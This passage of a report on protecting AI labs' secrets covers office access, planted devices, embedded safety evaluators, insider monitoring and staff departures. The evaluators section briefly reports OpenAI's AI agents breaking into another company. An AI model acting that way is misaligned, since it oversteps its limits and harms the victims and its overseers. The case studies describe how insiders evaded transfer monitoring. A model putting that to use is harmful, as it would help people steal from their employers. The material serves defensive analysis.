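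Hardware can do some of this work. A turnstile admits one person per swipe, and a pair of interlocking doors opens the second only after the first has closed. Both slow people down during the morning rush, and the company needs another entrance for wheelchairs and trolleys. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, describes security airlocks and fingerprint scanners at OpenAI. Other summaries of the same Financial Times story mention offline computer systems but no airlocks, so Wilkins may have misread "air-gapped", the usual term for such systems.

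After someone made threatening statements about OpenAI's San Francisco building, the company's security team asked staff not to let anyone tailgate. Staff probably comply while they are worried. If awareness fades as fast as it did in the research on telephone fraud, a company needs to repeat the request or install a turnstile.

### Meetups and parties inside the office

An office party brings together strangers, alcohol and talkative researchers after dark, when lit rooms are easiest to see into. Guests also take photographs. The party makes the escort rule unworkable too, because with 80 guests and ten hosts, each host would have to watch eight people while socializing.

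The company therefore has to secure the space instead of watching each guest. The event needs a floor or large room near the street that has its own entrance, cloakroom, guest Wi-Fi and toilets, and no whiteboards or team displays. One locked door separates the event space from the working floors, and an employee who isn't drinking stands at that door all evening.

Toilets are easy to overlook when planning an office party. If they are on a working floor, 80 guests making an average of 1.5 trips each, at five minutes a trip, need 600 minutes of escorting. Over a three-hour party, that keeps more than three employees busy the whole time, and guests will soon start going alone.

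A workable set of rules is short enough to fit in the invitation to staff:

- Guests register by name the day before, including partners, and reception checks everyone's identity.
- Guests and staff wear badges in different colours.
- Nobody takes a guest to see their desk.
- People take photographs only in front of one plain wall.
- Caterers stay on the event floor and in its kitchen.
- Staff who are working late use another entrance.
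- Two named people count the badges afterwards, check the toilets, cupboards and stairs, and take anything left behind to reception.

Employees are most likely to break the rule against showing guests their desks, because late in the evening a proud employee will want to show a friend where she works. The company can make this harder by programming the lift to reject ordinary staff badges on the event floor until the party ends.

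A company without a separate floor for events would do better to hold them in a rented bar. This keeps guests away from desks, but they can still talk to researchers, so staff still need the briefing they would get before a conference.

### Cleaners, repairs and shared buildings

Cleaners and maintenance workers often have better access than any visitor. They may work at night, alone, with a badge that opens most doors. The catalogue by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes bribery, vendors with access to information, ruses, planted devices and the removal of storage media. It lists these separately, but real operations usually combine several. For example, an adversary might pay a night worker to admit a man with a toolbox, who attaches a keylogger (a small device that records what someone types) and collects it a week later.

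There seems to be no published case of a cleaner stealing research from an AI company. A company can still remove the opportunity without treating cleaners as suspects. If they clean research areas during the day, while staff are at work, they don't need badges that work at night. Clean desks and locked screens leave little to read, and a team in a restricted room can put its own bins outside the door so cleaners don't have to go in. The company can also ask the contractor to send the same few people, and escort any unfamiliar replacement.

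Contracts matter because a cleaner may work for a subcontractor the AI company has never dealt with. OpenAI tells suppliers to screen the people who work on its contracts, where the law allows, and to have them sign confidentiality agreements. Suppliers must hold their own subcontractors to safeguards at least as strict, and must disable credentials within one business day after someone leaves. One business day is too long for a door badge, because someone dismissed on a Friday evening could still enter the empty office all weekend.

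Repairs are a good pretext for getting in, because someone who says the landlord sent him to fix a leak seems to be offering help. The receptionist should check with the landlord, using a number she already has rather than the one on the visitor's paperwork. If water is coming through the ceiling, she can let him in immediately with an escort and call while he works.

In a shared building, the landlord may hold keys to every floor and employ the night guard. Other tenants use the same loading bay and emergency stairs, and the cupboard where the company's network cables come in may open onto a public corridor. A new tenant should ask who has keys, change the locks on its research rooms, put its network equipment behind its own door and agree on emergency access with the fire service. It can arrange all this much more easily before it signs the lease.

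### Searching for planted devices

A bug sweep is a search for hidden microphones, cameras and other devices. Specialists scan for radio signals and compare the result with an earlier scan. They also take apart sockets and furniture, and use an instrument that can detect the electronic components of a hidden device even when it is switched off. The physical search is necessary because a recorder that only stores sound does not transmit, so a radio scan can miss it.

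Storage hardly limits how long such a recorder can run. Compressed speech at 16 kilobits a second takes up 7.2 megabytes an hour, or about 58 megabytes in an eight-hour day, so a 128-gigabyte card could hold about 2,200 working days. The battery will run out far sooner unless the device draws mains power, so searchers should look closely at chargers, extension leads and anything else with a plug. They should check gifts and decorations from outside just as closely before anyone puts them in a meeting room.

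Suppose a company sweeps a room every 90 days, and each sweep has a 70% chance of finding a device. Someone who plants one at a random time has 45 days on average before the first sweep. The chance that a sweep misses it adds more:

- Average time before discovery: 45 + 90 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 84 days

Monthly sweeps would cut this to 28 days, at three times the cost, but a secret that takes one sentence to explain can leak on the first day. A sweep is more useful just before a series of sensitive meetings, provided the company then controls who enters the room. If a repairman works there alone the next morning, the company can no longer rely on the result.

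For most companies, it makes sense to start with a cheaper inspection. An employee who knows what should be in the room can photograph the sockets, cables and backs of the computers, then check them against the photographs every week. She won't find a microphone inside a wall, but she may notice an extra plug between a keyboard and its computer.

### Phones, glasses, pendants and automatic notes

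People bring most recording devices into an office openly, in their pockets or built into their glasses. Bastille's *The Recorder in the Room* (2026) puts sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which contain a camera and microphones, at seven million pairs in 2025. It also describes a clip-on recorder weighing about 17 grams and pendants that record all day without anyone pressing a button. Bastille sells sensors that detect wireless devices, so it has an interest in making the danger look large, but its main point that a guard can't recognise every new gadget is easy to accept.

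The glasses have a small light that shows when they are recording. According to Bastille, the technology site 404 Media reported in October 2025 that a hobbyist was selling pairs with the light disabled for $60. Staff who are told to watch for the light will therefore miss anyone recording with a modified pair. Bastille also says that in January 2026 the US Air Force barred its members from wearing smart glasses with cameras or AI features while in uniform.

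Most people who record meetings only want notes. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes. A listener would forget or garble most of those words, but the transcript is complete and searchable, and it is often stored on another company's servers. Anyone who steals an employee's password may get months of transcripts without going near the office.

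Video-call software can have the same effect without any gadget. It may transcribe a meeting and email a summary to everyone on the invitation, including someone who left before the discussion turned to the ALPINE recipe. An outside participant may also bring his own note-taking assistant. The company should turn automatic notes off by default and approve one tool that stores transcripts with the compartment's other files. Before a sensitive discussion, the host should check the participant list and remove any assistant she doesn't recognise.

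For devices that people carry, a company can choose among several levels of strictness:

| Option | What people do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Etiquette | Ask before recording | People forget that a device is on |
| Declaration | Visitors list recording devices at reception, which puts stickers over cameras | Microphones still work |
| Device-free meetings | Everyone leaves phones, watches and smart glasses in lockers outside | Someone may hide a recorder |
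| Device-free rooms | The same rule applies at all times, and the computers inside belong to the company | Work is slower, and someone may still hide a recorder |

Wireless detectors are much more useful in the last two cases. In an open office, 300 people with three Bluetooth devices each produce 900 signals, and a recorder would add only one more. In a room that allows no wireless devices, the expected number is zero, so any signal from inside is worth investigating. A detector may still pick up a phone in the corridor, and it can't detect a recorder that has no radio.

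The rule needs exceptions for hearing aids, glucose monitors and similar devices. Staff should be able to register these privately, so they don't have to explain a medical condition to colleagues at the door. Bastille points out that software updates can add AI features or cloud connections to a hearing aid after an employer has approved it, so someone should review the register from time to time. An employee whose only prescription glasses contain a camera needs another pair, and the company can pay for it.

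Etiquette is probably enough for most meetings. For discussions of compartmented work, a company at ISL2 could install a row of lockers outside the windowless room at little cost. A permanently device-free room makes sense only once people use it for secret work most days.

### Threats to people at the office

Most publicly reported incidents at OpenAI's offices in 2025 and 2026 involved protests or threats of violence. One exception is the recorder that prosecutors accuse an engineer of hiding. No reported incident seems to involve a stranger who came in to copy research, though a successful intruder of that kind would leave much less evidence for reporters to find.

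In February 2025 the police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of OpenAI's office. That November the company locked down its San Francisco offices after an internal alert about an activist who had allegedly expressed interest in harming employees and might have tried to obtain weapons. The security team said there was no sign of an active threat, but told staff to take off their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Wired first reported the lockdown, and Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* identifies the activist as a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI.

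He was still missing in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Another activist from the group went to jail in December for allegedly violating a court order barring him from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025. That November, a member of the group's defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

Guards and photographs of a suspect at reception help against someone the company already considers a threat, but not against Rob, who has an invitation. Taking off badges in the street helps in both cases because it hides who works at the company from an attacker and from a collector looking for someone to befriend.

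In an emergency, evacuating people quickly conflicts with protecting information. In a fire, everyone must get out at once through doors that open freely, even if they leave a training recipe on the whiteboard. Afterwards, several hundred people return together, which makes tailgating easy. Locking screens automatically and requiring everyone to swipe back in reduce these risks without slowing the evacuation.

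During a lockdown, visitors may have to stay inside for hours, and the safest place for them is usually an interior room away from the windows. The company may have chosen the same room for secret discussions, so it should pick a shelter in advance and keep the walls bare. If there is no time to clear a room of confidential material, the company should still let people shelter there.

### Evaluators who stay for months

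In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match it. These evaluators don't fit the usual categories of employee and visitor. Unlike employees, who follow the company's instructions, they have to be free to criticise it. Visitors need an escort at all times, which is impractical for a visit lasting months.

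Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work within OpenAI for four months. If they all come in every working day, that is about 500 person-days, and providing one escort for every two evaluators would take about 250 days of staff time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, had six days on site, or 18 person-days at most. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). More time would not have solved that problem completely, but a visitor's schedule is clearly too short for this kind of work.

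OpenAI places several sensible controls on embedded evaluators. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI screens each evaluator for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before approving them, then provides devices and a temporary workspace on site for six weeks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

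The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two further measures under discussion: employees would observe the evaluators at work, and nobody could work inside two laboratories at once. The second is reasonable for individuals but would cause trouble if it covered whole organisations, because very few can do this work. METR, for example, has investigated an incident at OpenAI and is now investigating one at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR could instead compartmentalise its work by using separate teams that don't share notes.

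Observation may be acceptable while an evaluator reads source code, but it does real damage in an interview because the company learns which employee complained and what about. The terms for Apollo raise a similar difficulty, since evaluators contacted by an employee who is not on an approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected to this and to the lack of access to internal Slack, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

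OpenAI has some reason for caution, since small insights leak through unplanned conversations and Slack has held research documents, but limiting evaluators to a list of approved people is the wrong restriction. The company could let evaluators talk to any employee, in private, about safety practices and concerns, and restrict only the technical details of compartments the evaluators haven't joined. If a concern depended on those details, the evaluator could ask to join the compartment without saying who had prompted the request. Some secrets would probably leak this way, and the company would have to accept that to have evaluators who can find things it did not choose to show them.

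An evaluator's badge could open the common areas, the evaluators' lockable room and the compartments they are approved to enter. Evaluators would need an escort everywhere else. The badge could expire on the last day of the contract. Evaluators' notes would stay on devices in the building, in a store that research managers can't read.

Door logs need similar protection, because they would show whom the evaluators had met. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could hold the logs and open them only when someone suspects a leak. Under the agreement that Transluce describes, the committee already hears disputes about access and receives the unredacted report.

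Some organisations that the companies call evaluators should have a different badge. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, does its work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That makes its staff closer to contractors. Anthropic's first evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which already has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that firms doing this work shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory. A consultancy may also advise competitors, which is a security concern. Before issuing the badges, Anthropic should find out which other clients the team serves and who else at Accenture can read its notes.

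## Hiring, monitoring and parting with staff

An employee may have years to learn something useful, compared with an hour for a lunch guest and a few months for an embedded evaluator. An employee may also have a badge that works at midnight and a good reason to ask colleagues how things work. The table covers the period from an employee's application to their last day.

| Stage | Measure | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses |
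|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Screening | False qualifications, some conflicts of interest | Anyone who turns against the company later |
| First day | Signed agreements | Honest misunderstandings about what is secret | Deliberate theft |
| Daily work | Least access | Theft of material outside a person's job | Theft of whatever the job requires |
| Daily work | Behavioural monitoring | Unusual copying, log-ins from unexpected places | Speech, memory, photographs of a screen |
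| Daily work | Spot checks | Shared badges, papers left out, old permissions | Whatever happens on other days |
| Resignation | Exit interview | Unreturned devices, confusion about what stays secret | Lies |
| Last day | Access removal | Later log-ins and visits | Files already copied, and everything the person remembers |

Least access is the need-to-know rule applied to computers and doors: each person has only the permissions their current job requires.

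### Screening and agreements

Before hiring someone, a company can confirm their identity, degrees and previous jobs, speak to referees and ask about outside business interests. It should look up the referees' contact details itself. When Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, applied to a Chinese start-up programme called MiraclePlus, he listed as a referee a Google vice-president who had never met him. According to The Wire China, prosecutors said Ding had created the referee's email account and downloaded voice-changing software the day before a planned reference call. It is unclear whether the call took place, but the programme accepted him.

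Screening reveals little about what someone will do years later. When Google hired Ding in 2019, he had an American master's degree and had worked for two established chip-design firms. He began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020 and first copied confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, so no check in 2019 could have detected either. A company can ask every employee once a year about outside jobs and investments. Ding would presumably have lied, but a company can more easily act against an employee who gave a false answer than against one who was never asked.

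Stricter vetting has the same weakness. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* reports that US authorities accuse a Russian broker of buying hacking tools from Peter Williams, an Australian former general manager at an American defence contractor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave government-standard vetting until ISL4 or ISL5, and a private company can't issue security clearances itself.

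Before he started, Ding also signed an employment agreement in which he promised to keep Google's information secret, use it only for Google's benefit, retain no copies and avoid outside work directly related to its business, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). The agreement did not stop him, but such documents can help in court. To prove theft of a trade secret, prosecutors must show that the information was secret, that it was valuable because it was secret, and that its owner protected it. A company that never decided which information was secret will have trouble proving theft. Agreements, training records and access lists are evidence that the company protected its secrets.

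### Linwei Ding at Google

Google had more controls than most companies could afford. It logged file transfers, restricted sensitive material to staff whose jobs involved it, and limited network access for employees travelling to China. It also compared the times and places of badge scans with the locations of log-ins.

Ding got around the monitoring with an ordinary note-taking app. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A member of Google's security team testified that the copying removed author names and folder locations that the company's software used to recognise confidential material. Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023 he transferred 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in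 ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. During that year he accepted a post as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up. He later founded a company, Zhisuan, to build software for AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either job.

While a Google employee was in China looking for investors in late 2023, an intern swiped the employee's badge at the company's office to make it seem that he was there. His laptop's network address should have shown that he was elsewhere, but Google didn't notice the mismatch. The intern told the court that staff often swiped badges for colleagues after the company ordered them back to the office. Like tailgating, this habit was nearly always harmless, but it helped the employee hide his absence.

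Google received its first warning in early December 2023, when its systems detected that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator questioned him by video while he was in China. Ding said he had no other job and signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted all confidential files. The investigator closed the case.

Three weeks later, somebody outside the company told Google that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google then searched its older records and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

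In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* records. The judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions in August because the prosecution hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him for the thefts to 12 months in prison less one day, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

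Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

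Aschenbrenner cited this prosecution in 2024 in arguing that China was collecting the laboratories' secrets. The trial only partly supports this claim. It showed that an engineer at a leading AI company could take thousands of pages over a year without the company noticing. But the secrets concerned chips and the software that runs data centres, not methods of training models, and prosecutors had no evidence that Ding forwarded the files to anyone.

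### Two leakers among 2,000 staff

Insider-threat software flags behaviour that is unusual for a particular person or job, such as copying an entire repository or logging in from another country. Even Google struggled with the volume of data, since its software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. A system that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those events would raise 600 false alerts a day. Reviewing each one for 20 minutes would occupy 25 analysts full time.

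Counting people instead of events makes the problem easier to see. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 staff are leaking secrets. A monitor catches 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- Leakers flagged: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- Innocent staff flagged: 1,998 × 0.01 = about 20
- Share of flags that are correct: 1.8 ÷ 21.8 = about 8%

About eleven of every twelve people flagged have therefore done nothing wrong, although the monitor sounds very accurate. If it runs every month, and each innocent person has an independent 1% chance of being flagged each time, about 227 innocent people (1,998 × (1 − 0.99¹²)) will be flagged at least once in a year. A company that treated each flag as an accusation would wrongly accuse more than a tenth of its staff in that year.

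A second check makes the flags more reliable if it uses different evidence. Suppose an analyst examines the files behind each flag, correctly clears 95% of the innocent staff and mistakenly clears 10% of the leakers. That leaves 1.6 leakers and one innocent person, so about 62% of the remaining suspicions are correct. This is enough to justify a conversation, but dismissing everyone still on the list would mean firing an innocent person. The improvement will be smaller if the same harmless event, such as moving to a new laptop, both triggers the software and misleads the analyst.

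A company should search the records it already has before it interviews an employee. The search doesn't harm an innocent employee, while an interview embarrasses an innocent employee and alerts a guilty one. Google interviewed Ding first. If it had searched his earlier uploads that day, as it did three weeks later, it would probably have found more than a thousand files that he left out of his affidavit. A signed denial is useful because a lie in it may later be evidence, but a company shouldn't close a case because an employee has signed one.

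A fair procedure might work as follows. Two people other than the employee's manager review each flag and save the relevant logs before anyone can delete them. If the records don't explain what happened, the reviewers ask the employee, who can bring a colleague. They write down why they closed or continued the case, and the company deletes the file on a cleared employee after a fixed period. The manager never hears about a flag if the employee is cleared, so it can't affect a promotion.

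The 90% detection rate in this example is too high for insights small enough to share in conversation, because the software monitors only computers. If one of the two leakers only talks, the software detects 0.9 leakers on average, and the share of flags that are correct falls to about 4%.

Random spot checks find some things software misses, but they are unlikely to catch a particular person. Suppose a guard checks ten of the 2,000 staff each day to confirm that whoever swiped a badge is really in the building. Someone who is secretly abroad for 15 working days has a 7% chance of being caught (1 − 0.995¹⁵). The checks would still discourage the casual badge-swapping that Ding's intern described, and a real mismatch would then be easier to notice.

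### When a thief photographs the screen

In February 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three Silicon Valley engineers: sisters Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, who had worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, who worked at another technology company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the sisters sent Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform, and the group later copied them to personal devices and to work devices at other companies. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) identifies the technology as Google's Tensor processor for phones, so the alleged theft did not involve AI research.

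Google's monitoring detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She then signed an affidavit saying she had shared nothing confidential outside the company. Prosecutors allege that this was false, and that over the following months she and her husband photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential material from Google and his employer. The night before the couple flew to Iran that December, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of her husband's work screen with her phone. The defendants are presumed innocent unless a court convicts them.

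If the account is correct, the couple switched from a method that left a trail in the transfer logs to one that left almost none. The software can record that an employee opened a document, but it can't detect someone photographing the laptop screen with a phone. An unusual run of documents opened late at night is still worth checking, although it could just as well be somebody preparing for a meeting. A canary trap, which gives each reader a slightly different version of a document, might help trace a photograph that later turns up.

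Reducing what a person can display at home is simpler. A company could let staff open its most sensitive documents only in the office, in the device-free rooms it already uses for secret meetings. This is inconvenient, so it makes sense for a training recipe but not for the whole codebase. Revoking access does not help with copies already on someone's own devices, as Google's action in August 2023 shows.

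### Xuechen Li's departure from xAI

Xuechen Li was an engineer at xAI who helped develop its chatbot, Grok. In the summer of 2025 he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million in xAI shares. He resigned three days after selling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI alleges that he copied confidential files on 25 July, the day of his second share sale, which the company had arranged in the hope of keeping him.

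xAI discovered the copying in a routine security review after he had left. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, it claims that he renamed and compressed files, deleted system logs and, on 14 and 15 August, admitted the theft in a handwritten document in the presence of his criminal defence lawyer. All this comes from xAI's side of the lawsuit. On 2 September a judge granted a restraining order that barred Li from communicating with OpenAI about generative AI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had its information, as described in Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). Li's lawyer didn't oppose having an order, but warned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil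 Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order was a temporary measure and not a finding of guilt.

Both Ding and, according to xAI, Li took files before they announced they were leaving. When anyone resigns, the company should therefore review at least the previous few months of their file transfers, on the same day if possible. Reviewing everyone who resigns avoids implying that a particular person is under suspicion. The share sale would have been a poor warning sign by itself, because many loyal employees sell shares when they can.

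Ding's last days at Google show why a company should cut off all of a person's access at once. Google suspended his access to its internal network within an hour of receiving the tip. At 7:30 the next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge, and by 8:00 he was deleting thousands of files from his laptop. Google locked the laptop half an hour later. A company should have one procedure that cuts off the network, laptop, chat, cloud accounts and doors together, and should tell reception not to issue that person a visitor's badge. When someone leaves on good terms, the company can remove them from sensitive compartments when they give notice and cut off the rest of their access at the end of their last day.

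The exit interview can help honest employees, though it will not catch a thief. The interviewer can go through the compartments the employee belonged to and point out which findings are still secret. This is also the time to collect devices, ask about work files in personal accounts and hand over project descriptions approved for use in a résumé. Someone who admits to having an old design document at home should be able to return it without an argument.

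### What would have caught them

Google already had the data to catch Ding. Automatically comparing his badge and laptop locations would have exposed the false attendance, and searching his past uploads after the first alert would probably have exposed the rest. Google's system did not compare the locations, and the investigator accepted a denial. Transfer monitoring led Google to cut off one of the three engineers, but only a rule keeping sensitive documents in the office would have made it much harder to take the alleged photographs at home. Log review found Li's alleged copying, but a limit on how much one person could export might have stopped it the day it happened.

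In published accounts, none of these cases seems to have begun with low-effort collection, such as overhearing a secret at a party or reading one through a window. The closest example is an exchange in August 2022 between Ding and the chairman of the Beijing start-up. The chairman asked whether Ding knew an internal Google library and suggested that he tell the start-up's software group about it the following Thursday. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. By the time of this exchange, he had already accepted the start-up's job offer and uploaded hundreds of documents.

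Talk may still do harm that is missing from the known cases, because it leaves prosecutors little evidence. But the known losses suggest that a company should not let rehearsing for conversations at parties take up the time staff need to read the transfer logs.

### What leavers remember

In the same exchange, the chairman asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that the documents were subject to them, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". Many engineers probably believe this, and it is half right, because people may take their general skill and experience to a new employer. But trade-secret law protects more than documents. The charges against Ding covered secrets "communicated" as well as those copied or uploaded, so telling a rival a trade secret can be illegal too.

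In AI research, it is hard to separate a departing employee's general skills from her employer's confidential knowledge. Suppose Hannah leaves for a competitor. She is free to use her skill at finding faults in large training runs, but she must not describe her old team's method of learning from customers. She also remembers three other methods the team tried and abandoned. If her new colleagues propose one of those, she may steer them away without explaining why. The competitor then benefits from her former employer's failures, although a court could not easily identify anything she disclosed, and she may not realize she influenced the decision.

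A non-compete clause would avoid this difficulty by barring a departing researcher from joining a competitor for a time. But nearly all such clauses are unenforceable against employees in California, where many AI companies have their offices, so a researcher there can leave one laboratory on Friday and start at another on Monday. This freedom lets people leave bad employers and helps ideas spread, and laboratories that lose staff to competitors also hire from them.

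Suing the new employer is difficult as well. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left to join OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). An amended version failed in June, when Lin ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI also hadn't shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

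The order against Li could bar him from discussing generative AI with OpenAI until he no longer had xAI's files, because there were supposedly files to delete. A similar order would be hard to write for someone who had taken only memories, since no one could confirm that the memories were gone.

Paid leave before joining a competitor is a gentler alternative. The employee stops work and loses access but keeps her salary while the secrets she knows become less valuable. How much this helps depends on how quickly they lose value. If an insight loses half its value every four months, six months of leave reduces its value to 2^(−6/4), or 35%, of what it was. If it loses half its value every two years, the same leave reduces it only to 84%.

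A Californian employer probably can't impose such paid leave on someone who wants to resign immediately, but it can offer attractive terms. It should reserve the offer for people who have important information that will soon lose its value, such as the design of a model due for release in three months. Paying every departing engineer to stay at home would be very expensive and protect very little. Some researchers will refuse anyway, because six months is a long time to be away from such a fast-moving field.

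The new employer can also take precautions by telling recruits in writing not to bring files and by first assigning them to a project unlike their last one. This protects it from a lawsuit. It also has an interest in other employers doing the same, because its own staff will one day leave.

### Suspicion by nationality

Because Ding is Chinese and the three engineers charged in 2026 are Iranian, some managers may conclude that they should watch staff from certain countries more closely. The US government tried something similar with the China Initiative, which began during the first Trump administration. Under it, the Justice Department brought a series of mostly unsuccessful prosecutions of American academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups criticised the initiative, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022, as The Wire China recounts.

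Ding's case also raised doubts about fairness. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected a claim that they had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, Law360 reported. The theft convictions rest on what Ding did with the files, so a prosecution can be well founded even if the decision to bring it was partly political.

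Nationality is also a poor way to detect leakers. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 staff in the earlier example come from China and, to make the strongest case for suspecting them, that both leakers are among them. Only 0.3% of the Chinese staff would then be leaking. The behavioural monitor was right about 8% of the people it flagged, which is about 25 times that rate. A company that watched only Chinese staff would also miss an Australian like Williams, who had dealings with a Russian broker. xAI's complaint against Li concerns an American competitor.

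A more serious argument is that some governments pressure their citizens abroad or try to recruit them. Ding applied to a Shanghai talent programme. An employee with parents in an authoritarian country may also be easier to threaten. But employees under pressure need to be willing to ask for help, and those who already feel like suspects are less likely to go to the security team. The company could promise confidential help to anyone facing threats.

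Rules about conduct can cover most of the risk. They can require everyone to declare outside jobs, foreign government funding and investments in competitors, and to take a clean laptop to countries where the company expects searches or hacking. Google similarly limits network access by destination. Travel rules affect people with family in those countries more, so the company should lend them equipment and approve their visits quickly. It can also check each year whether reviewers question or dismiss staff of some nationalities more often than others after the same kind of alert.

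### Rivals, reporters and regulators

The measures in this section could also help a company find and silence a whistleblower. Logs show who opened a troubling safety report, exit agreements can bar departing staff from speaking out, and a company can use "mishandling sensitive information" as a pretext for dismissing an inconvenient employee. Some OpenAI staff may already worry about this after the disputed dismissals of Aschenbrenner and the three safety researchers.

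A company needs to distinguish between leaks to rivals, leaks to the press and protected disclosures. Suppose Hannah discovers that her managers have hidden a failed safety test. This doesn't excuse sending the model's training recipe to a competitor. If she tells a reporter about the test, the public may benefit, but the company may have a legal claim against her, and rivals can read the article too. If she reports the test to a regulator with authority over it, her report may be a protected disclosure, meaning that the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. The protection depends on where she works, what she reports and to whom, so she would be wise to ask a lawyer first.

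These cases can overlap. A reporter may receive the recipe along with the test result, and a regulator may need technical details to understand what went wrong. Hannah can reduce the harm by passing on only what is necessary to explain the danger. The company should consider whether she did so when it decides how to respond, and should treat one page about a safety test differently from 14,000 pages about chips.

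Confidentiality agreements need the same written exception for whistleblowers as the rules on conversation do. Exit agreements should not make earned pay or shares depend on a promise never to criticise the company. A company can protect a training recipe without banning criticism, so such a ban will make staff doubt the rest of the agreement.

Monitoring software should not record who contacts a regulator, a lawyer or the internal reporting channel. If an alert involves someone who has recently raised a concern, a reviewer outside the management chain should decide whether the inquiry is genuine. The reviewer can ask whether the company investigates other people for the same conduct. For example, if half the research staff share drafts with outside friends but only the person who raised a concern is fired for it, the firing is suspicious.

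A thief could file a complaint to protect himself, which may concern security staff, but the complaint should only guarantee him an independent review, not prevent one. The transfer logs would still record what he took and where he sent it, and copying an entire codebase to a personal account is hard to explain as a report to a regulator.

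## How defence and intelligence organisations handle the same risks

Like AI companies, defence contractors in the United States employ engineers who go to conferences, share flats and leave for competitors. When the government gives a contractor classified information, federal rules govern who may see it, where staff may discuss it and which friendships they must report. An AI company's own research isn't normally classified, so the company can adopt whichever of these rules it finds useful.

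The table's column on technology companies describes common practice, though individual companies differ. The column on AI companies combines what the companies have published with what newspapers have reported.

| | US organisations with classified work | Typical technology company | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is secret | Information classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret | Whatever the employment contract calls confidential | Model weights, and some projects and model designs |
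| Who may know | People with a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know | Anyone whose account can open the file | OpenAI: staff admitted to the project. Anthropic: for weights, staff whose access a second person approves |
| Where staff may discuss it | Never in public places. The most closely held intelligence only in accredited rooms | Wherever they think it sensible | OpenAI: not in front of colleagues outside the project. No known published rule for homes or parties |
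| Whom staff must report meeting | Suspected foreign intelligence officers, close foreign contacts, anyone who tries to elicit information | Usually nobody | No known published rule for ordinary staff |
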